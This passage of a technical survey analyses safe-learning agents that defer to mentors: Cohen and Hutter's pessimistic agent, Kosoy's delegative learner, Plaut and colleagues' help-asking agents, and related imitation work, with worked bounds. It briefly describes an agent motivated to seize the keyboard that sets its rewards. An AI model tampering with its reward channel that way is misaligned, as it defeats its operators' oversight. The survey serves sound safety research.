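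The designer picks a number β between 0 and 1. At each step the agent selects world-models in order of weight, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds β. The pessimistic value of a policy is its lowest expected reward in any of these models. Later rewards count for less, and all values lie between 0 and 1. The agent follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

Suppose the help desk agent has three main models of its reward. Under *closures*, the reward depends only on the number of tickets closed. Under *reading*, a supervisor also penalizes closing tickets without reading them, and under *quality*, the supervisor penalizes every shortcut. The table shows each model's posterior weight and the value of each policy. The remaining 0.03 of the weight is spread over many other models.

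| Policy | Closures (0.60) | Reading (0.30) | Quality (0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tickets in order | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Take the easy tickets first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Reply with stock text | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Close every ticket unread | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With β = 0.5, the agent considers only the model *closures* and closes every ticket unread. With β = 0.8, it also considers *reading*, so it sends stock replies, which have the best worst case. With β = 0.95, it considers all three models and answers tickets in order. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which averages over the models, would close every ticket unread.

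### When the agent defers

A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so it would learn little on its own. It therefore has a mentor, either a human or another policy that people already consider safe. The agent keeps a second set of posterior weights over possible models of the mentor, and updates them only when the mentor chooses an action.

To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world-model and one mentor-model in proportion to their weights, and calculates the expected reward if that mentor acted in that world. If this reward exceeds the agent's own best pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the next action. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the chance of deferring is half the difference between the two values. For example, it is 0.3 if the expected reward is 0.8 and the pessimistic value is 0.2.

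The agent also defers whenever its best pessimistic value is zero, which means that for every policy, some top model predicts no reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that this happens only finitely often if real rewards always exceed some fixed positive amount.

### The safety theorem

An event E is again a set of histories, here ones that end with an action. E happens when someone takes an action that brings the history into that set. Because an event can depend on the whole history, "the program now holds ten units of the commodity" is an event, even if each purchase is harmless on its own.

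Let w be the prior weight of the true environment. Now imagine a copy of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Let c_E be the copy's prior weight divided by w. Cohen and Hutter prove that

P(the agent itself causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β)/(c_E·w).

If E has never happened and the mentor never causes it, it will probably never happen during the agent's lifetime, however long that is. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

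The theorem requires the agent's world-models to include both the true environment and the copy. Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that runs within some limit on time and memory, such as a limit that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The copy is therefore included if a program can check for E quickly enough. Because the copy checks for E at every step, each check can use only about the model's total running time divided by the number of steps so far.

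### Why the theorem holds

The true environment and its copy make identical predictions until E happens, so until then the copy's posterior weight remains c_E times that of the true environment.

The models outside the agent's top set have a total weight of less than 1 − β, so the copy must be in the top set if it weighs more than 1 − β. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero, because it earns nothing in the copy. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that policy. Otherwise, the agent defers. The agent itself does not cause E in either case.

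This step relies on the agent choosing among deterministic policies. A policy that caused E with only 1% probability would still keep most of its value in the copy, so the agent might choose it.

The agent can therefore cause E only if the copy's weight falls to at most 1 − β, so the true environment's weight must fall to at most (1 − β)/c_E. Evidence rarely misleads the agent this badly, because the inverse of the true environment's weight stays the same on average after each observation. Suppose the true environment has a weight of 0.1 and gives two outcomes equal chances, while its only rival gives the first outcome a 90% chance. The true environment's weight falls to 0.058 after the first outcome and rises to 0.357 after the second. The inverses of these weights are 17.2 and 2.8, which average 10, the inverse of 0.1.

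By Doob's inequality, a fair, non-negative bet has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Otherwise, someone could profit on average by buying the bet at the start and selling it when it reached that value. The true environment's weight therefore has at most a 1/k chance of ever falling to w/k. Setting w/k equal to (1 − β)/c_E makes 1/k equal to the theorem's bound.

### How pessimistic the agent has to be

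Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 0.1, the copy's relative weight c_E is 2^−20 (about one in a million), and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure. Then

1 − β = 0.01 × 0.1 × 2^−20 ≈ 10^−9,

so the agent has to consider models that cover all but a billionth of its posterior. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit of program, 2^−20 corresponds to an event that takes only 20 extra bits to describe. Each further bit halves the permitted 1 − β.

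Experience can raise w. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while, and the agent could then use the resulting posterior as its prior. In the example, this can raise w at most tenfold. It leaves c_E unchanged, because no observation made before E happens can distinguish the true environment from the copy.

The proof covers many events at once. In the example, the guarantee fails only if the true environment's weight falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Unless that happens, the agent respects the precedent for every event whose c_E is at least 2^−20, so the overall chance of failure stays at 1% however many such events there are.

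However, these events include harmless, beneficial and even unavoidable ones, such as the arrival of step n of the agent's life. The corresponding copy is a world in which the reward stops at step n whatever anyone does. If this copy is in the top set at step n, every policy has a pessimistic value of zero and the mentor has to act.

Cohen and Hutter do not draw this consequence, but it can be used to estimate how often the mentor must act for the guarantee to hold. Suppose a world whose reward stops at step n has a relative prior weight of 1/n², as it would if n were described in 2·log₂(n) bits. With the β from the example, the mentor then has to choose each of the first 1,024 actions, unless the 1% failure occurs.

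| Extra bits to describe the event | 1 − β for a 1% failure limit | Opening steps left to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10^−9 | about 1,000 |
| 40 | 10^−15 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 10^−33 | about 10^15 |

At one step per second, 10^15 steps would take more than 30 million years. A prior that gave less weight to worlds where the reward simply stops would shorten this period, but the designer would have to avoid also giving less weight to worlds where a real catastrophe ends the reward.

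Cohen acknowledges the general problem in a forum post with the same title as the paper (michaelcohen, 2020). A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and he does not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubts that a method with no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

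Less pessimism might suffice for some failures. Suppose a person types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent might consider two models, one in which the reward measures how satisfied the operators are and another in which it is whatever someone types on that keyboard. An agent confident in the keyboard model has a reason to seize the keyboard. If the satisfaction model is also in the top set, seizing the keyboard has a low pessimistic value, since it would not satisfy the operators. β then only has to be large enough to include one fairly likely model, rather than a copy with a weight of one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter offer this as motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter.

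### Performance compared with the mentor

If the mentor-models include the true mentor and the world-models include the true environment, then any shortfall in the agent's expected future reward relative to the mentor's tends to zero over time with probability 1.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the mentor's policy stays noticeably better than the agent's. The agent then keeps deferring with a probability that does not shrink to zero, so it repeatedly sees the mentor's policy carried out for stretches of any given length. Its top models come to predict the results of these stretches accurately, and the pessimistic value of copying the mentor for that long approaches the true value. The agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so its own policy must do at least as well. Any remaining advantage of the mentor must come from rewards after the stretch, but those rewards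 count for as little as we like if the stretch is long enough, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem compares the agent's policy with the mentor's from the agent's current position. If the agent has already driven away most of the help desk's customers, it only has to do as well as the mentor could with those who remain. A regret bound would be stronger, because it would limit how much the agent loses compared with a mentor who had acted from the beginning. But Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments, because some mistakes are permanent.

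They also prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero. Shah summarizes this as a finite number of queries, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves. For example, an agent that deferred with probability 1/t at step t would ask about 14 times on average in the first million steps, but would never stop asking.

Neither result bounds how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level. Later work, such as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026), makes the further assumptions that finite-time guarantees need.

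The argument that the agent would greatly outperform a human mentor is informal. For an agent with β = 0.99, Cohen and Hutter suggest asking how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed. They tentatively answer "very often". But the safety example needs a β of about 0.999999999. People presumably miss far fewer patterns that are this close to certain, so an agent this pessimistic has less room to outperform its mentor.

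### Actions the mentor would never take

Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary called "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", a phrase Cohen reused in the title of his 2024 paper on KL penalties. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action to which the mentor gives zero probability. This follows from applying the safety theorem to the event that the agent or the mentor takes such an action. The theorem implies that the agent is unlikely to be the first to do so, and the mentor never does by definition.

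The corollary requires a program that can check quickly whether the mentor's probability is exactly zero. For a human mentor, that program would probably be long, so c_E would be tiny. The corollary also rules out very little if the human has some small chance of doing almost anything.

The agent can still take an action far more often than the mentor does. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin at each step. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails ½. The mentor averages 0.75, and the agent must eventually do at least as well from every step onward, including steps at which it chooses tails. Alternating is not enough, because with a discount of 0.9 per step, a sequence that begins with tails and then alternates is worth only about 0.74. The agent therefore has to choose heads more often than tails, and Cohen and Hutter prove that its long-run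 share of heads stays above one half for every β.

Suppose an observer is undecided between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor makes every choice, the chance that the observer ever becomes 99% sure of the bias is at most about 1%, by Doob's inequality. If the agent runs instead and the bias is small enough, the observer is certain to become 99% sure of it, however pessimistic the agent is.

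Cohen and Hutter suggest that we might be glad of this, since heads is plainly the better choice. But the example also shows a weakness in the safety theorem. The observer becoming 99% sure is itself an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not take the action that completes it. The event happens anyway, so the mentor must take that action. Whenever a lucky run by the mentor sets a new record for heads, the agent could stay near that record instead of letting the surplus disappear, and the next lucky run would start from there. An event that the mentor alone would cause at most about 1% of the time thus becomes certain, although the agent never takes the final step.

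Designers can conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen only if the mentor would not cause it, whatever the history, including histories that the agent has shaped. A person's good record in ordinary circumstances doesn't show that they meet this condition.

### Precedents and delayed harm

The theorem stops protecting against an event once the event has happened. Suppose the mentor overrides a safety alarm once, correctly judging it false, and the reward continues as usual. This refutes the copy in which overriding the alarm ends all reward, and the agent may now override real alarms. The event "someone overrides a real alarm" is still unprecedented, but it takes longer to describe, so ruling it out requires a larger β.

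A mentor's mistake can also set a precedent for harm. If the mentor sends a customer's password to the wrong person and the reward doesn't reflect the damage, the agent learns that such messages are acceptable. A quantilizer's density-ratio cap would limit how often it repeated the mistake, but the pessimistic agent has no such cap.

Delayed harm is harder to cover. Suppose the agent tells a customer on Monday to delete a backup, and the customer's disk fails on Friday. If the event is "the customer has lost the data", it enters the history on Friday whatever anyone does next. Every policy then has a pessimistic value of zero in the copy, so the agent defers, and the event formally counts as the mentor's under the theorem.

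To protect against the advice itself, the event has to be something like "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to data loss". michaelcohen points out that this is also an event, but may belong to a higher complexity class. A program that checks for it has to predict an action's consequences, which can take much longer than recognizing a loss that has already occurred. If the check takes too long, the theorem does not apply to the event, however large β is.

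### What designers have to trust

Unlike a quantilizer, the pessimistic agent needs no base distribution in advance. When it defers, the real mentor chooses the action, so the choice contains no fitting error.

The agent learns models of its mentor but uses them only to decide when to defer, and the safety proof does not depend on their accuracy. If none of them resembles the mentor, the agent may defer too often or too rarely and may never match the mentor's performance, but the bound on unprecedented events still holds.

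The theorem gives no bound if the true environment is missing from the agent's world-models, because w is then zero. The assumption that the true environment is among them, called realizability, is mild if the agent considers every computable world, but then no computer can calculate its posterior exactly. If the class is instead limited to models that use little time and memory, it may exclude a world that contains the agent's own computer, because an agent that runs every model in the class uses more computation than any one of those models can.

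Designers also have to choose β without knowing c_E or w. According to michaelcohen, they need only an upper bound on the computational complexity of the bad outcome. A bound on running time can show that a suitable β exists, but choosing one also requires a lower bound on the copy's prior weight, which depends on the length of the outcome's description in the agent's modelling language. Nobody knows that length for an outcome such as "everyone is probably about to be dead". The description might be short if the true world-model already represents people, but it might be very long if a program has to recognize them from raw camera images.

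If the event takes 40 bits to describe instead of the 20 the designer assumed, the theorem's bound with the example's β rises from 0.01 to about 10,000, which guarantees nothing. The agent will still behave cautiously towards simpler events, so the designer would not be able to detect the mistake from its record up to that point.

### Approximating the agent

Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating the agent has to examine every possible future up to a planning horizon. With a discount of 0.99 per step and a permitted error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. If each step has only eight possible outcomes, there are more than 10^414 possible futures.

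The printed algorithm also differs from the definition. It picks the worst model separately at each step of a plan, so it can use incompatible models at different steps. The definition uses a single worst model for the whole future, which can give a higher value. The safety argument works for both versions, since an action that causes E still has a value of zero, but the proof that the agent matches its mentor applies to the version in the definition.

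Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), presents this agent alongside the imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), which is built on similar principles. He concludes that both need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty. The thesis contributes a faster method for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that provide uncertainty estimates with their predictions. The method's running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data, while the standard method's grows with the cube of that amount.

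His later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, replaces the search through all plausible models with a trained adversary. The adversary learns a world-model that fits the data almost as well as the best available model but gives the agent as little reward as possible. The agent then trains inside this world-model. For example, if every lie in the training data received the lowest reward, the adversary can choose a world-model in which all lies receive it, including lies that no human would detect. The agent can then learn, by trying such lies in training, that they receive the lowest reward.

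The adversary might find a plausible disaster for every action, leaving the agent unable to act. Cohen's remedies include adding data on courses of action that turned out well and limiting pessimism to selected questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. Limiting pessimism to selected questions would avoid the long opening period under the mentor's control, since the agent would no longer have to account for the possibility that its reward might stop at the next step. But designers would again have to write a list of harms.

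Cohen argues that an overly pessimistic agent would at least fail gracefully rather than catastrophically. That is reasonable where an idle agent does no damage, as at a help desk whose staff can take over. But a trained adversary can also be too weak. The safety proof depends on the agent considering the copy in which E ends all reward, and training may never find that copy.

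## Agents that ask for help, with bounds in finite time

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has no limit on how long it takes to match its mentor or how much it loses on the way. Other agents have regret bounds that limit both, but those bounds require stronger assumptions about the mentor or the environment.

### Why a learner cannot test for traps

Most learning algorithms with regret bounds try every action and keep what works. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple case where this fails. In one environment, an agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped.

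Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it chooses action a with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, and one of these is at least one half. Over 1,000 steps, it therefore loses at least about 500 on average in one of the two environments, and this loss grows in proportion to the number of steps.

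Standard theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that someone resets it from time to time. Some results instead measure regret only from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap incurs no regret. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for such guarantees in general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

If a mentor always takes the safe action, the agent can solve the two-action problem by watching the mentor once, because it then learns which environment it is in.

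### Delegating to a mentor who avoids traps

Kosoy's agent starts with a list of N hypotheses. Each one pairs a finite Markov decision process with the policy that the mentor would follow in it. The true pair must be on the list. At each step the agent either acts itself or delegates to the mentor and sees which action the mentor takes.

The mentor must never take an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε in every state. If all actions are safe, a mentor who chooses at random can meet both conditions. The theorem compares the agent with the optimal policy, so the agent may have to do much better than its mentor.

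The agent works in stretches of a fixed number of steps:

1. At the start of a stretch, it samples a hypothesis in proportion to its current probability.
2. At each step, it works out which action is optimal under that hypothesis.
3. If every hypothesis still on the list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities after each step and drops any hypothesis that falls below a threshold η.

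If the agent drops the sampled hypothesis partway through a stretch, it takes any action that passes the test in step 3, or delegates if no action passes.

As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent only takes actions that the mentor might take, so it never enters a trap. The chance that it ever drops the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), averaged over the hypotheses.

The agent also learns from each delegation, because it delegates only when the hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do. Kosoy proves that each delegation provides at least η·ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)) nats of information on average, and the agent has at most ln N nats to learn. With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, each delegation provides at least 0.00038 nats on average, and the agent has at most 2.3 nats to learn. It therefore delegates at most about 6,000 times on average. Its chance of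 dropping the true hypothesis is at most 9%. Lowering η to 0.001 reduces that maximum to 0.9% but raises the limit on the average number of delegations to about 60,000.

Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the agent's effective horizon, where γ is the discount per step. With suitable choices of η and the length of a stretch, average regret per step shrinks as H^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long therefore gives a tenth of the average regret and ten times as many delegations. In full, the regret bound is

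C·(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) / H)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, τ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is a constant that Kosoy does not specify. Suppose C and τ are 1, and there are ten hypotheses and four actions, with ε = 0.1. The bound then falls below 0.1 only for horizons longer than about 6 × 10¹¹ steps, or 20,000 years at one step per second.

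The theorem also requires a mentor with exactly zero probability of entering a trap. A person who would delete the customer database by mistake once in a million days doesn't qualify. If the agent's hypotheses include this mistake, deleting the database passes the agent's test, and the agent will do it whenever the sampled hypothesis ranks it first. As with the pessimistic agent, nothing limits how often it repeats the mistake, because the test only checks whether the mentor's probability of taking the action is zero.

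### The chance of avoiding every catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not use a list of possible environments. At each step t, their agent sees an input x and either takes an action y or asks the mentor. The probability that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before, is μₜ(x, y). The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run is the product of these probabilities, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

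An agent that avoids catastrophe 99.9% of the time at each step falls short of a perfect mentor by 0.001 per step, but over 1,000 steps its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the planned length of the run, T, increases, and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) compared the logarithms of the two products instead when they presented the work at a machine learning conference. The change matters when the mentor is likely to fail. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through the run, an agent's plain regret can't exceed one in a million, even if the agent is certain to cause a catastrophe. With logarithms, an agent with a one-in-a-trillion chance has a regret of 13.8 against the same mentor.

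The agent never observes μ, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on μ, so the guarantee holds simultaneously for every μ that meets the assumptions. Like the density-ratio inequality, the guarantee covers harms that nobody has specified.

The main assumption, called local generalization, is that a mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If each input x is a list of n numbers and the mentor takes action m(x), then for any other input x′

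|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

For example, a mentor's decision about a £50 refund should be nearly as safe for a £51 refund. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the situation is described in numbers. If the cancer risk of a spot on an X-ray jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a poor description, because it would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 mm as similar even though their risks differ. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

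### Mentors too complex to learn

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the time horizon T. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The construction uses random numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs. It divides this range into sections, and in each section one of two actions is correct. The correct action is perfectly safe. The wrong one is safe at the edges of the section and becomes riskier towards the middle, as fast as L allows. An answer in one section reveals nothing about which action is correct in the others.

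Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections then have no answer. If the agent guesses wrong in half of them, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is 0.0025%, but the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps.

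To rule this out, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in a class can produce every combination of two possible answers. The class of rules "escalate any refund above a certain amount" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule escalates the smaller of two refunds but not the larger.

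A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are also smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution. This is a density-ratio cap on the environment. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class always agrees with the mentor. For the refund rules, the Littlestone dimension is infinite if amounts can have any number of decimal places.

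### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues give a general version of the algorithm. The agent first makes a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives them equal weights. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws a proposed action, giving more say to policies with larger weights.
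2. It checks whether the mentor has given that same action for a stored input within a distance r of the current one.
3. If not, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the input with the answer.
4. If so, it takes the proposed action.
5. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm each one can do. The random questions in step 5 limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor. The distance check ensures that the mentor has approved the same action within a distance r, so by local generalization each mistake adds at most L·r to the chance of catastrophe.

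This agent uses a learned model of the trusted policy, and its guarantee still holds because it asks its mentor for help before acting on the model in unfamiliar situations. Unlike a quantilizer with a learned base, it also has no proxy utility that could favor actions the model gets wrong. However, it only tries to copy its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can improve on its mentor's policy.

### How long a run the bound needs

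The rates depend on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Plaut and colleagues choose r = T^(−1/(n+1)) and have the agent ask roughly k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions. If the Littlestone dimension is d, the agent makes at most d·T/k mistakes on average.

With one feature, d = 1, L = 1 and a run of 100 million steps, the agent asks about a million random questions and makes at most 100 mistakes on average. Since r is 0.0001, each mistake adds at most 0.01% to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of at most 1%. The distance check also triggers questions, but only tens of thousands if inputs lie between 0 and 1.

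In general, with d and L equal to 1, the added risk and the share of steps with random questions are both T^(−1/(2n+2)). Getting both down to 1% takes far longer with more features:

| Features (n) | Steps needed | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ | 3 years |
| 2 | 10¹² | 32,000 years |
| 5 | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 10 | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10³⁶ years |

With ten features and a million steps, the agent asks random questions on 53% of steps, and the bound on the added risk is also 53%. Both figures are this high because the stored answers have to cover an n-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded mentor decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions. The 2024 version of the algorithm has a slightly lower risk but asks more questions. For one feature, its regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3) and its questions grow roughly as T^(5/6),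 compared with T^(−1/4) and T^(3/4) for the version described here.

The agent also has to know T in advance. According to Plaut and colleagues, the standard doubling trick removes this requirement by having the agent plan for a short run and start again with twice the length each time a run ends. That works for average losses, but the total risk cannot approach zero because it always includes the risk from the first run. Designers can still limit the total by making the first run long. If the first run in the one-feature example lasts 100 million steps, the bounds for successive runs are 1%, 0.84%, 0.71% and so on, which never add up to more than 6.3% however long the agent operates.

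### From avoiding catastrophe to limiting harm

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with traps and no resets. The later paper shows that the same algorithm does, even with infinitely many states. Regret now compares the mentor's run with a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. If the agent enters a trap at the first step and the mentor avoids it, regret accumulates at every later step.

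Local generalization here means that using the mentor's answer from a nearby state changes the probability of any set of next states by at most L times the distance between the two states. The agent's small departures from the mentor then add up to a small total chance of reaching a state the mentor would not, which can reduce reward by at most one unit per step for the rest of the run. In the one-feature example, a total chance of 1% means an average loss of about 0.01 per step.

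The agent never uses the reward, so Plaut and colleagues' theorem applies to any reward between 0 and 1. It therefore also bounds harm. If we define the reward as one minus any per-step cost between 0 and 1, the agent's average cost exceeds the mentor's by at most about 0.01. Unlike a quantilizer's bound, this bound adds to the trusted policy's harm instead of multiplying it. If the mentor's average cost is one in a million, the bound allows the agent's to be about 10,000 times as large.

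### Learning from several mentors

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a finite-time result for a simpler relative of the pessimistic agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models allow rewards as low as −L. After a long period of high rewards, the agent has, by its own models, little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes the next step.

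To learn from its mentors, the agent also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. A randomly chosen mentor then acts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, each of these periods lasts about 230 steps around step one million, and the agent acts for about 100 steps between them, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. By step 10¹², this share falls to about 4%.

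Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps at which some mentor would do noticeably better than the agent grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), leaving aside mentors whom the agent almost never selects. But they compare the policies from the agent's current position, so a trap the agent has already entered adds no regret. A separate safety theorem addresses this danger by showing that the agent's own optimizing policy does not cause a simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. They report that this bound, unlike Cohen and Hutter's, does not weaken as the environment becomes more complex.

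### What each result assumes

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues | Ebtekar and Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Never enters traps, sometimes acts optimally | Follows a fixed rule from a known, learnable class | One or more policies, whose precedents the agent may follow |
| Environment | One of N known candidates with finitely many states | Any number of states, which the agent observes fully | One of countably many world-models |
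| Measure of similarity | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Comparison | Optimal policy, from the start | Mentor, from the start | Best mentor, from the agent's current position |

Plaut and colleagues assume the least about the mentor's judgement, because their bound is relative to whatever the mentor does. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the bound allows 1 percentage point of added risk, the agent's chance is at most 6%. But they also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input, which excludes a person who treats identical refund requests differently on different days. Kosoy allows the mentor to act at random.

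The other two agents reason about entire world-models, so they don't need to measure similarity. Kosoy's agent can do this exactly, because her list of world-models is finite. Ebtekar and Cohen's result covers far more environments, but because it includes every computable one, their agent, like Cohen and Hutter's, can't be computed exactly.

### Recognizing unfamiliar situations in practice

Plaut and colleagues compare their distance check to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and say that building one remains a major open problem. An experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) illustrates the difficulty. The researchers trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right wall, then tested it on levels with the coin elsewhere. During testing, the agent could ask for help from a second agent that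 had trained on levels with the coin elsewhere.

The agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do, for example when the probability of its preferred action was lower than in 80% of training situations. Across 1,000 generated levels for each method, asking when unsure always gave better results than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely.

But the agent mostly asked for help after reaching the right wall and finding no coin there. It rarely asked when it passed the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the real difference from training. Running past a coin in a game does little harm, but if the agent had run past a person who needed help, it would have asked too late. An agent's uncertainty about its next action is therefore a poor substitute for the distance in the theorem, because the agent can be confident in situations where its training no longer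 applies.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing, which always earns zero. The agent can instead commit, which means running an existing policy that works well on typical inputs. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

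If inputs can be extremely unusual, an agent that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret. Caution does not help if every input is far from typical, because the agent can't learn whether committing is safe on such inputs without risking an enormous loss, and if it always abstains, it may miss a gain at every step.

The algorithm abstains on any input farther than ln T from the typical one. It divides the remaining region into small cubes and commits in each until the rewards show that committing there is harmful. With L = 1 and a million steps, one commitment can lose at most about 14 times the largest possible gain. For inputs within ln T of the typical one, the bound on total regret grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1). An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, and with one feature and every constant set to 1, the algorithm's bound falls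 below T only after about 25 million steps.

The algorithm avoids the two-action problem because doing nothing is known to be safe and because losses near typical inputs are small enough to recover from. Liaw and Plaut point out that any single loss in their model becomes negligible if the run is long enough. The loss from a trap grows with the length of the run, so their guarantee does not cover traps.

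## An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an agent that learns the trusted policy while it works, in a world that never restarts. Like the agent of Plaut and colleagues, it only copies its demonstrator and has no proxy utility. It doesn't need to measure how similar two situations are.

### How copying errors compound

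Behavioural cloning, the method Carey used, is the simplest way to copy someone, but a clone's mistakes change the situations it meets later. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if a clone errs with probability e per action in the situations the demonstrator meets, its regret over T steps can be of order T²e.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the clone never recovers from its first mistake and loses one unit of reward at every step from then on. With e = 0.001, it loses 4.9 units on average over 100 steps and 368 over 1,000, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss 75 times as large. If the clone recovered after each mistake and lost only one unit each time, these losses would be 0.1 and 1. The paper also proves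 that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can query the demonstrator while learning.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, avoid it by assuming that the demonstrator is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, that the learner's class of policies contains that rule, and that training uses the logarithmic prediction loss. They analyze whole runs instead of counting errors step by step. With a million candidate policies and a task of 100 steps, reducing the expected loss to one unit takes about 1,400 recorded runs instead of 140,000, ignoring constant factors.

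It also matters in practice whether the class contains the demonstrator's rule. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) made expert language models by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, so that a student starting from the same base could represent the expert exactly. The student matched the expert on arithmetic and maths problems just by cloning its answers, and letting the student query the expert during training improved neither accuracy nor speed. But when the GSM8K answers came from a much stronger model of a different family, the student that cloned them fell well short of that model.

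The theory behind these results assumes that the learner can train on many separate runs. Cohen and colleagues point out that many tasks allow only one. A self-driving program can learn from crashes only if it gets a new car after each one. Likewise, a sales representative cannot restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation would cover everything clients need.

### Acting on the lowest probability

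The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of models of the demonstrator. Each model gives the probability of every action after any history, and each has a prior weight. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, but only when the demonstrator chooses the action. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps every model that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it.
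2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
3. It uses the leftover probability, θ, to ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

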